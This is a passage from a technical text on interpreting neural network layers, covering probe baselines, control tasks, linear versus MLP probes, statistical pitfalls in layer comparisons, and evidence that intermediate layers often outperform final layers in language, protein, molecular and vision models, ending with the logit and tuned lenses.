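A depth profile shows how well one kind of probe, trained on one dataset, can predict a property from each layer. If the curve rises between two layers, that kind of probe can predict the property more easily from the later one, so its usable information, as defined earlier, has grown. The network may have computed something new between those layers, but there are other explanations. The words of the text may be enough to predict the label, layers with random weights may produce the same rise, or the probe may have memorised its training data. Even if checks rule these out, only causal tests can show whether the network uses the property.

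Small bumps in the curve are often noise. A probe with accuracy $p$ on $n$ test texts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 6 percentage points for accuracy near 50% on 64 texts. Differences between neighbouring layers are usually a little less noisy, because the same texts tend to be hard at both layers.

### The input embedding

The easiest check is to fit a probe to the embedding (layer 0), before any block has run. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) does this with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model with 26 layers. The prompts were fixed templates containing a positive or negative adjective, and no adjective in the 48 test prompts appeared in the 144 training prompts. A linear probe for sentiment scored 100% at layer 0 and at least 96% at every other layer. Separating the adjectives did not prevent the high score at layer 0, because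 the embedding of a new positive adjective lies close to those of positive adjectives in the training prompts. The results show that sentiment is readable throughout the model, but not where the model computes it, since these prompts don't require the model to compute it.

Leung then changed the label to the exclusive or (XOR) of the adjective's polarity and negation, so that "not terrible" counts as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither word alone gives the answer. Leung averaged activations over tokens, so at layer 0 the linear probe can only add up one number per word, and no such sum can represent XOR. Accuracy at layer 0 was exactly 50%. Over the next seven layers it was 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97% and 98%, and from layer 8 on it was 100%. (The dip from 64% to 56% is five of the 64 test prompts.) Both probes reach 100%, but only the second curve is evidence that the layers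 combine the two words. Leung concludes only that this probe can read the result by layer 8, not that the model computes negation there.

The check works here because the embeddings are averaged. At layer 0, the last token's embedding contains information about that token only. A probe on it will score at chance even when a single word earlier in the text settles the label, and the curve will rise as soon as attention copies that word's information to the last token. The right baseline for last-token probes is a classifier that uses the whole text, such as one trained on the average of all the embeddings or on word counts.

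Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, found that such a baseline can perform nearly as well as a probe on activations. They took 16 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and labelled eight as knowledge (e.g. anatomy and law) and eight as reasoning (e.g. algebra and formal logic). Last-token probes on five models recovered the label with a macro-F1 of 0.78 to 0.81 (macro-F1 is an accuracy-like score averaged over the classes). They then reduced the activations and short character sequences from the prompts to 64 numbers each, and trained the same classifier on both. The activations scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher than the text, and the difference was not significant in any model.

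Probe accuracy can also stay flat across layers while the representation changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) trained probes to identify which of five categories a system prompt belonged to, using the difference between activations with that prompt and with a reference prompt. In 14 models, the probes exceeded 85% accuracy at every layer and averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing. But a measure of similarity between the overall geometry under the two prompts dropped at particular layers. The data had only 19 system prompts, so unless the cross-validation kept all examples of each prompt in the same fold, a probe could do well by recognising individual prompts.

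### An untrained network

Untrained layers can make a property easier for a probe to read. Alain and Bengio put linear probes throughout a small convolutional network for classifying MNIST's handwritten digits, before training the network. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% along the network, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. A random layer followed by a ReLU computes many arbitrary non-linear functions of the image, and a linear probe can often find a useful combination of them. The same fall in a trained network would have looked like a result of training.

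A network with randomised weights provides a baseline for a depth profile when the same probes are fitted to its activations on the same inputs. Only the gap between the trained and untrained curves can be attributed to training. In a language model, one can also keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers after them, to isolate what those layers learned to do with the words.

A small gap between trained and random weights is hard to interpret, however, because training changes several things at once and their effects can cancel. A trained layer that scores the same as a random one may still be doing something quite different. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a convolutional layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, with trained and with random weights. The gap varied from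 one image classifier to another. To find out why, they copied single properties of the trained weights onto random ones. Copying the singular vectors (a weight matrix's input and output directions) improved reconstruction in 11 of 13 models, while copying the singular values (how strongly the matrix scales each direction) tended to make it worse.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also learn the task itself, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a second task that has arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. The word keeps its tag wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help with this task, and the probe has to recognise each word and remember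 its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They applied it to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers. On the first layer, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

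Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. These are the results for the linear probe, with an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings as a baseline:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than those on layer 2, which barely beat those on the untrained layers, but layer 2 clearly has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 can rely more on word identity, which is easier to read close to the input.

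I would not treat selectivity as the better score in general, though.

The tagging probe and the control probe are trained separately, so a high control score shows that word identity is available at that layer, but not that the tagging probe relied on it. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. If each label depends only on the word, any layer that encodes the word's identity also encodes its label.

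How the labels are randomised also matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. If every text gets its own random label and the test texts are new, no probe can beat guessing, however flexible it is, so the control reveals little about memorisation. Hewitt and Liang's version works because the same words recur in the training and test data. Leung used shuffled labels, and the sentiment probe's selectivity peaked at 0.73. The probe scored 100% there, so the control must have scored 27%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With 48 test prompts built from the same templates, a shuffled control is noisy, and averaging over many shuffles would make it more reliable.

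A good control preserves the shortcut that the analyst suspects a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position still predicted the labels equally well. All 50 probes at the layers of interest beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

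### Linear and non-linear probes

As the XOR example showed, a property may still be present even if a linear probe can't detect it. So when a linear probe's curve falls, it is worth refitting with a more powerful probe, usually a small MLP.

Across 25 language models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes for a word's dictionary form (the same for "walks" and "walked") generally do best in the early layers and then get worse. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear accuracy falls from 80% at a quarter of the depth to 61% halfway through, but an MLP probe's accuracy falls only from 96% to 90%. Most of the linear drop comes from information that is still present but that a linear probe can no longer read.

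The pattern does not hold in every model. In BERT Base, both kinds of probe lose about 26 points between a quarter of the depth and the last layer. An MLP can also do worse than a linear probe. At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP scores 7.5% and the linear probe 53%. The linear probe's score shows that the information is available, so the MLP's failure must come from its training or its size, since it has only 64 hidden units, which is few for a task with so many possible answers. A low score from a powerful probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

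An MLP probe sometimes does little better than a linear one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) compared the two at 42 layers of a model. Both reached about 80% at detecting whether an answer had bypassed the model's written reasoning. On a task with three classes, the MLP was consistently about 7 points better and peaked at 75.3% at layer 23. Both probes read a compressed version of the activations, which kept 52.7% of the variance at layer 22. This compression can itself change the depth profile, because a property that lies in the discarded directions will seem absent.

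Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to Spiridonov and colleagues, some want the simplest probe possible, so that any success is due to the representation, while others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information present.

An ideally powerful probe would make depth profiles uninformative. If it read each layer's full activation, its curve could never rise, and in a standard text generator, which loses no information about the prompt, the curve would be flat. The probe therefore has to be limited, but a linear limit is somewhat arbitrary, since the network's own later layers are non-linear and can use information that a linear probe misses. Hewitt and Liang found such a gap in ELMo's first layer when they trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. An MLP reached 92.3%, while a bilinear probe,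 the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0%. However, the MLP also scored 93.0% on the control task, so the comparison doesn't settle how much of its advantage comes from ELMo.

A linear probe is suited to finding where a property becomes easy to read, and a more powerful probe to testing whether the property is still present. It helps to report results for several probe sizes. Spiridonov and colleagues started with a linear decoder and added progressively wider MLPs. The wider decoders recovered more, but in 18 of 20 cases the width did not change whether trained or random weights did better. Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking an MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

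### Data from another source

A probe can pass all of these checks and still have learned a pattern specific to its dataset. To test for this, researchers can train the probe on one source and score it on another, or at least hold out whole groups of related texts.

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad held out whole subjects, so a probe tested on anatomy had not been trained on any anatomy questions. They also divided the subjects into two arbitrary groups unrelated to knowledge or reasoning. A probe trained on every subject could predict the group significantly better than chance, presumably by recognising the subjects, but a probe tested on unseen subjects could not.

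Their significance test treats the subject as the unit. They repeated the analysis for all 12,870 ways of dividing the 16 subjects into two groups of eight, choosing the best layer afresh each time so that the search over layers could not inflate the result. The true division did significantly better than most of the alternatives in all five models. The label can therefore be recovered on new subjects, but the text baseline showed that the wording of the prompts could explain most of this. The best layer and component also changed when they switched to other sets of tasks, so there is little reason to expect the best layer for monitoring "reasoning" on one benchmark to be the best on another.

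### How precisely layers can be ordered

Many papers use depth profiles to claim that a model handles one thing before another. Supporting such a claim takes more data than showing that a property is readable at all. Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) is unusually explicit about the limits of these claims. Bouwens trained 128 probes on four models, using 215 prompts from 16 task categories, to test whether the categories become readable in the same order in different models.

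That works out at about 13 prompts per category, so a single prompt can shift a category's accuracy by 7 points. The comparison between models has only 16 data points, one per category. By the usual approximation, a study with $n$ data points has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of

$$\rho = \tanh\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right),$$

which is 0.65 for $n = 16$, the figure that Bouwens gives. The study would therefore often miss a moderate agreement between two models. To detect a correlation of 0.3 equally reliably, it would need about 85 categories.

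The order also depended on the preprocessing. Bouwens standardised the activations by default. With the same models and prompts, the ranking from raw activations had a correlation of only 0.287 with the default ranking, and the ranking from activations divided by their length had a correlation of only 0.101. With 16 categories, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Bouwens therefore claims only a coarse pattern of early, middle and late layers, in which spatial navigation and logical reasoning, for example, become readable earlier than some other categories.

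Depth may not be the most useful variable. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the idea that BERT, an early transformer, goes through the stages of traditional language processing in order. Using a probe that also accounted for token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those tied to depth.

### Curves with more than one peak

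Reporting only the best layer hides the rest of the curve. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) examined seven concepts in 35 language models and found an average of 2.2 separate regions per concept and model, each with its own peak. In Pythia-1.4B, the curve for temporal order peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. An early peak may come from words that signal the concept and a later one from context, but Henry's check against the token embeddings did not confirm this for the earliest peaks.

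The number of peaks depends on the detector. Henry's detector counts a peak that rises by as little as 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and merges two peaks if the valley between them is shallower than 3%. Researchers need to replicate peaks this small on new texts before interpreting them.

It also depends on what the curve measures. Henry plots the distance between the class averages divided by the overall spread within the classes:

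$$S = \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0)}},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. As Henry points out, two layers with the same $S$ can differ in how well a linear probe could separate the classes. The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows the reverse. There the class averages differ by (2, 1) and the variances are 4 and 0.25, so $S = \sqrt{5}/\sqrt{4.25} = 1.08$. Now suppose that the next layer adds a third, independent coordinate with a variance of 16 and no difference between the classes. $S$ falls to $\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{20.25} = 0.50$, yet the Fisher discriminant ignores the new coordinate and keeps its AUROC of 0.94. If a later layer removes the coordinate, $S$ recovers, and the curve has two peaks although the classes were equally separable throughout.

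### Matching the check to the curve

Each shape has several possible explanations, and a different check separates them.

| Shape of the curve | What it is compatible with | Check that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Flat and high from layer 0 | The words give the label away; or the task is too easy to show differences between layers | A classifier on the text alone, then labels that no single word can reveal |
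| Rising | Training taught the layers to work out the property; random layers would do the same; or attention moves a telltale word's information to the token being read | An untrained network with the same probe, and a classifier on the whole text |
| Peaked | Later layers discard the property; they keep it in a non-linear form; or the peak is specific to one dataset | A more powerful probe with its own control task, then data from another source |
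| Double-peaked | Word cues early and context later; a change in spread between the peaks; or noise | A regularised linear probe in place of a distance measure, on a fresh sample of texts in which the telltale words are balanced across the classes |

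## What comparing layers has revealed

In a network trained for a single task, probes for that task tend to improve all the way to the last layer, as Alain and Bengio's did in ResNet-50. But engineers train most large models on a general objective, such as predicting the next word, then freeze them and use their activations for other tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment. Skean and colleagues compared the layers of language models on such tasks and found that the last layer is seldom the best. Researchers have since reported the same for models of proteins, molecules and images. How much better the earlier layers do depends heavily on how one measures it, and some of the published figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

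### Thirty-two text tasks

Skean and colleagues tested several kinds of model. Pythia and Llama 3 are transformers that predict the next token. BERT fills in masked words, and each token can attend to words on both sides. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information along the text in a recurrent state instead of using attention. The team turned each text into a single vector at every layer and scored these vectors on 32 English tasks from the standard Massive Text Embedding Benchmark.

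On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. This held for every architecture tested, including BERT and Mamba.

Some of this gain may come from choosing the best layer by its test score. Chance is unlikely to explain an average gain of 16% across 32 tasks, but it could explain much of a 2% gain.

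The choice of tasks matters more. Only ten of the 32 are classification tasks, which train a classifier on the vectors. The other 22, such as clustering articles or ranking similar questions, mostly use the distances or angles between the unmodified vectors. As with Henry's distance measure, large variation along an irrelevant direction can lower a layer's score even if a linear probe could easily recover the relevant property from that layer.

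Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, used only classification tasks. They trained logistic regressions on representations from nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, for 24 tasks in 31 languages. Moving from the last layer of the residual stream to 60% relative depth changed a model's average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. Eight of the nine models improved, but only one by more than a point. The comparison with Skean and colleagues is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that the middle of the stream is only slightly better than the last layer for a trained classifier.

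Changing both the layer and the component helped more than changing the layer alone. Before the residual stream enters a block's MLP, a normalisation step rescales it. Reading this rescaled vector at 60% depth raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points over the last layer of the stream. Part of the gain may come from scaling, which affects both averages over tokens and probes with a weight penalty. Rescaling each token's vector in the ordinary stream in the same way would test this.

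### Matrix-based entropy

To explain why the middle layers do well, Skean and colleagues measured how evenly each layer spreads its vectors over the available directions. Put $N$ vectors in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and compute $K = ZZ^\top$, which contains the dot product of every pair. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$ divide the total squared length of the vectors among independent directions, and $p_i = \lambda_i / \mathrm{tr}\,K$ is the share that falls along direction $i$. The matrix-based entropy of order $\alpha$ is

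$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

Skean and colleagues mostly use the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which is the familiar Shannon entropy:

$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

One can read $e^{S_1}$ as the effective number of directions. Here are two small examples, with natural logarithms:

| Eigenvalues | Shares | $S_1$ | $e^{S_1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 1.39 | 4.00 |
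| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97, then 0.01 each | 0.17 | 1.18 |

Both sets of vectors occupy four directions, but the second set lies almost entirely along one of them. A larger $\alpha$ gives the biggest eigenvalue more weight. With $\alpha = 2$, the first set's entropy stays at 1.39 and the second set's falls to 0.06.

Prompt entropy applies the measure to the token vectors of a single text. Dataset entropy applies it to one average vector per text, showing how far apart the texts are.

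This entropy measures how evenly a text's token vectors spread across different directions, not how much information a layer contains. If all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, the entropy is close to zero, but small differences between them can still identify every token. When Skean and colleagues call a layer compressed, they mean that a few directions dominate.

### The dip at mid-depth

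In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. In BERT it stays high, changing only mildly in the middle layers, and in Mamba the curve is flatter than in Pythia. Skean and colleagues think next-token training causes the dip by leading a model to filter out non-local details in its middle layers. BERT's tokens have access to the whole text at once, so BERT has less need to discard anything.

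The dip deepens as training proceeds, and among Pythia models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters, it is deeper in the larger ones. The earliest layers hardly change after the first phase of training. Further training on mathematics and written-out reasoning can also alter the entropy. Qwen 2.5-Math, which was trained this way, has higher prompt entropy than the ordinary Qwen 2.5.

The massive activations described earlier could be a simpler cause. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,622 at the first token, has a square of about 6.9 million. An ordinary token in the same layer, with 4,096 values of roughly 0.3, has a squared length of about 370, so 99 of them add up to about 37,000. In a text of 100 tokens, the first token therefore accounts for over 99% of the total squared length, and the prompt entropy cannot exceed about 0.06, compared with a maximum of 4.6 for 100 tokens, however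 varied the other tokens are.

This calculation assumes that the token vectors keep their original lengths in the formula. If they do, massive activations would produce the right shape, because they appear at an early layer, persist through the middle and vanish near the end. They would also fit another observation by Skean and colleagues, who measured entropy after each component of a block. The outputs of the attention layers and MLPs showed only mild compression, and entropy dropped markedly after these outputs were added to the residual stream. We would expect this if a single block writes a huge value and the stream then carries it along.

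One result suggests that outliers do not fully explain the middle-layer dip in entropy. When Skean and colleagues replaced a growing share of a text's tokens with repeats of others from the same text, the entropy of Pythia's middle layers fell sharply. If one token determined nearly all of the entropy, repetition among the others would have little effect. Recomputing the entropy curves without the first token and other outliers would show how much of the dip remains.

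Whatever its cause, the dip is not necessary for the middle layers to do well, because they have the advantage in BERT and Mamba without a strong dip. Skean and colleagues report that their measures correlate strongly with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, with lower-entropy layers doing better. But neighbouring layers resemble each other, and two curves that bend near the middle can correlate strongly even if neither causes the other.

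### Proteins

Protein language models apply language modelling to sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Many learn by predicting amino acids hidden during training. In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) compared every layer of 13 such models on 15 tasks, using a linear probe and one that looks up the ten most similar training examples.

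Out of 186 combinations of model and task, the last layer was best in 21% with linear probes and in 16% with nearest-neighbour probes. Most tasks concerned whole proteins, such as predicting a protein's melting temperature or its location in the cell. On these, performance typically rose steeply over the first few layers, peaked between 10% and 90% of the way through the network, and then declined. On the three tasks that concerned single amino acids, such as predicting whether each one belongs to a helix, performance kept rising through almost all the layers.

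Counting how often an earlier layer performs best is poor evidence on its own, because in a model with 30 equally good layers, the last would come first only one time in 30. The shapes of the performance curves across layers are more convincing, because they recur when the analysis changes. The best layers for the two kinds of probe were typically only two apart. For four datasets, Joeres and colleagues also compared two tasks on the same data, such as a coarse and a fine classification of where proteins are located. The average correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.996. In a test on the ESM-2 family, 15% of the data was enough to find a layer that reached at least 95% of the best layer's performance.

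Performance can also level off in later layers without falling. *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (2026) cites earlier work in which ESM-2's performance on tasks unrelated to protein structure stopped improving in the middle layers. In that case, using features from later layers takes more computation but neither improves nor reduces accuracy.

### Molecules

In *Unlocking Chemical Insights*, Pinto (2025) tested five pretrained models of molecules on 22 tasks from drug development, such as predicting toxicity or how the body absorbs a compound. An intermediate layer outperformed the last one in 81% of the combinations of model and task. The average gain was 5.4% and the largest was 28.6%.

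A layer other than the last scored best in 81% of cases, which is no more often than chance would produce. The models have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers. If all the layers of a model were equally good and only noise separated them, some layer other than the last would score best with probability 11/12, 14/15, 4/5, 4/5 and 3/4 respectively, which averages 84%. Pinto also picked the best layer by its test score, which inflates the average gain, and more so in models with more layers to choose from. The two deepest models did show the largest gains, 7.9% and 6.7%, compared with 3.7% for the model with four layers.

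Pinto then fine-tuned each model up to a chosen layer and discarded the rest. In 71% of cases, stopping at an intermediate layer did better than fine-tuning the whole model, with an average gain of 8.5%. Pinto ran each configuration only once, but layers that did well when frozen also tended to do well after fine-tuning, which suggests that some of the differences between layers are real. No particular depth stood out. The molecular results are compatible with a middle-layer advantage but are only weak evidence for one.

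### Images

Skean and colleagues tested five vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and treat the patches as tokens. In four of them (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), the accuracy of probes on ImageNet rose all the way to the last layer rather than peaking at an intermediate layer. The fifth model, AIM, learns to predict the next patch, much as a language model predicts the next token. It did best at intermediate layers and also had the dip in entropy. Skean and colleagues concluded that this style of training causes the pattern. It cannot be the only cause, since BERT and many of the protein models learn by filling in gaps and still do best before the last layer.

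Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, point out that the training data of those four models included ImageNet. They probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 other collections of images. The last layers did well on photographs of flowers, but were clearly worse than the middle layers on small photographs covered in speckle noise. When the team fine-tuned the model on a collection and probed it again, the last layer was the best.

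They interpret this as an effect of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested on. They ranked the collections by shift using the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which was 99% on the flowers and 90% on the speckled photographs. This measure is rough, because noise makes pictures harder to classify regardless of the training data.

The larger study by Odonnat and colleagues extends the comparison to 15 image models and 18 datasets. For each model and dataset, they computed the gain from reading the best combination of layer and component instead of the last layer's output. The gain rose with the average error on the dataset, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this correlation is a ceiling effect. Using the last layer's output, the 307-million-parameter version of DINOv2 classified 99.6% of the flower images correctly, so no other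 layer could add more than 0.4 points.

Measuring the gain as a share of the remaining errors makes the trend less clear. In the same model, the best combination removed 18% of the errors on photographs of food, 21% on quick line drawings and only 6% on microscope images of cells, the hardest dataset. The study also found smaller gains in model families with more pretraining. This fits the idea that such models were trained on more kinds of image, but the study notes that these families differ in many other ways.

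Choosing the best layer of the residual stream recovered only 32% of the gain on average, and 39% for the language models. In 65% of the pairings, the best component was the inner layer of the MLP, after its non-linear step. A study that uses only the residual stream can therefore miss the most useful activations in the block, even if it finds the best depth for the stream.

#### One network, several best layers

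In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the frozen layers of a 50-layer image model from Meta on a range of tasks. The model had learned to match pictures and videos with their captions. Detecting objects worked best at about layer 40, and tracking them through a video worked best at about layer 30. On most tasks, performance fell quickly towards the end of the network.

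They then connected the model to a language model and trained it further, taking the output from one of three layers and discarding the layers after it:

| Task | Layer 41 | Layer 47 | Layer 50 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents, charts and text in images | 65.5 | 65.9 | 56.6 |
| Questions about pictures | 75.4 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| Questions about videos | 53.9 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Writing captions | 112.8 | 115.7 | 116.7 |
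| Average | 76.9 | 78.1 | 75.9 |

Layer 47 has the best average, but nearly all of its lead over the last layer comes from documents and charts. The two layers barely differ on questions about pictures and videos. The last layer is the best of the three at writing captions, the task closest to the model's original training. (The caption score can exceed 100.)

### Brain activity

Researchers also compare layers by how well they predict recordings of human brain activity. People read or listen to a text while a scanner records their brain activity, and a regression predicts the recordings from a language model's activations for the same text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of this work, reports that prediction is often best at intermediate layers. In one of the studies it covers, Aw and Toneva tested four encoder-decoder text models. The final layer was not the best predictor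 in any of them, before or after fine-tuning. Speech models follow a different pattern.

Comparisons with brain recordings are useful because nobody chose the recordings with a particular layer in mind. They are also hard to interpret, since anything in the activations that varies with the recordings can raise the score, even something as simple as word length. If the score peaks at an intermediate layer, that layer's activations predict the recordings best, but the model and the brain may still process language differently.

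### Why the last layers fall behind

The most natural explanation is that the last layers specialise in the training objective. A language model's final activation has to produce scores for the next token, and whatever helps with that may get in the way of other uses. Joeres and colleagues tested this idea with three experiments:

- They probed protein models on the models' own training objective, predicting hidden or upcoming amino acids in 10,000 proteins. The error fell at almost every layer, up to the end.
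- They fine-tuned one model, ESM-2 150M, on six whole-protein tasks in turn. Performance on the new task then generally rose from layer to layer, where before it had peaked earlier.
- They probed the fine-tuned versions on hidden amino acids again. These did worse than the original model.

Bolya and colleagues got a similar result with images. After further training alongside a language model, the last layer of their image model became its best layer for every category of language task they tested. This included finding the object a phrase describes, although the new training data contained no examples of that task. The ability was already present in the middle layers, and the training made it available in the last layer.

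Bolya and colleagues tested changes to the original training recipe. Larger batches and a different optimiser helped the model fit its objective but did not improve its best layer for detecting objects. Other changes improved the best layer a great deal while the last layer stagnated. They conclude that the final layers work as a decoder, turning general features into the output the objective requires. In one of their smaller models, this decoder takes up six layers.

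However, fine-tuning experiments cannot separate specialisation from distribution shift. Fine-tuning a model on noisy photographs gives it a new objective and also adapts it to the noise. Separating the two effects requires holding either the data or the task fixed.

Two comparisons vary the task while keeping the data nearly the same. Joeres and colleagues used one collection of proteins to test classification of each protein's overall fold and labelling of the local structure at each amino acid. Performance on the second task, which is closer to the training objective, rises almost to the last layer, whereas fold classification peaks earlier, though still fairly deep. The difference may also be partly due to the fold probe using an average over the whole protein. Bolya and colleagues used COCO photographs for both object detection and captioning. Detection was best at about layer 40, while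 captioning, averaged over COCO and two other collections, was best at the last of the three layers tested. A difference in images can hardly explain this, so the task must matter.

In the larger study, Odonnat and colleagues kept the task fixed. They trained probes on clean photographs in ten classes and tested them on photographs with added noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the best layer shifted earlier and its advantage over the last layer grew, so the best depth depends on the data as well as the task. But the corrupted images differed from both the probe's training images and the model's, so the result may partly reflect which layers' outputs change least when an image is corrupted.

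The evidence from proteins on this point is mixed. Joeres and colleagues measured how well models predict amino acids in proteins with little similarity to any in a major database. In the early layers, the error was about the same as for familiar proteins, but it fell much less in the deeper layers than it did for familiar ones. This suggests that late layers specialise in familiar data as well as in the training objective. When the team predicted how well artificial enzymes work, they found no consistent pattern, and they do not think that closeness to the training data determines which layer is best.

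The two explanations are compatible. Training fits the last layers to a particular output and kind of data, and if either changes, an earlier layer can be the better choice. Specialisation has broader support because it also explains why the last layers do well on certain tasks: captioning in the image model, single amino acids in the protein models, and ImageNet classes in an image classifier.

Another explanation is that the last layers compress too much. Research on classifiers has found that late layers move each example towards the average of its class, an effect called neural collapse. This helps with the original classes but removes distinctions that a new task may need. Related work on a "tunnel effect" found that later layers keep compressing classes that are already linearly separable, which harms performance on unfamiliar data. Both findings come mostly from networks trained for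 a single task, and they fit the vision transformers trained on labelled images reasonably well.

Explanations based on compression fit language models less well. By Skean and colleagues' measure, Pythia's vectors are most compressed in the middle layers, where they are also most useful, and less compressed at the end. If compression explains anything here, a moderate amount of it would have to help. Skean and colleagues make this case, saying that the middle layers discard noise while keeping what matters. This explanation is hard to test because we can only tell afterward which details were noise.

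None of these explanations predicts exactly where the peak will be. All the whole-protein tasks differ from predicting amino acids, yet early layers are best for predicting the brightness of fluorescent proteins and late layers are best for predicting protein folds. Joeres and colleagues tried to predict the best layer from three measures of the activations' geometry: the number of independent dimensions, the share of variance in the first ten principal components, and the stability of each protein's neighbours from one layer to the next. None worked, so they had to find the best layer by probing.

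## Reading an earlier layer through the model's vocabulary

A probe tests a layer for one property that someone must choose and label in advance. Without this step, a lens maps an intermediate activation of a language model to a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the analyst reads the highest-scoring tokens. The main lenses are the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and compared it with the other two, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic.

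### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's own final step to an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(r_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(r_l)),$$

where $r_l$ is one token's residual stream after block $l$, norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. It needs no training.

The final vector $r_L$ is $r_l$ plus whatever the later blocks add, so, leaving out the normalisation, the model's final scores are

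$$W_U r_L = W_U r_l + W_U \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

The logit lens keeps only the first term. It shows which tokens would get the highest probability if the remaining blocks added nothing, an assumption that is approximately right near the end of the network.

After an earlier layer, the remaining blocks still have a lot to add, and they can also read a concept from one direction and write it back along another. The logit lens assumes that layer $l$ already stores "Japan" along the direction that the unembedding reads as "Japan", but only the last layers have to use the unembedding's directions. As a result, the lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, according to work by Belrose and colleagues cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026).

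Gurnee and colleagues give an example in which Sonnet 4.5 has to identify Mars before it can name the planet's colour. In the upper layers, the logit lens shows "Mars" and then "red". Below 58% of the model's depth, it shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

### The tuned lens

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues proposed training a translation for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$:

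$$\mathrm{lens}(r_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l r_l + b_l)).$$

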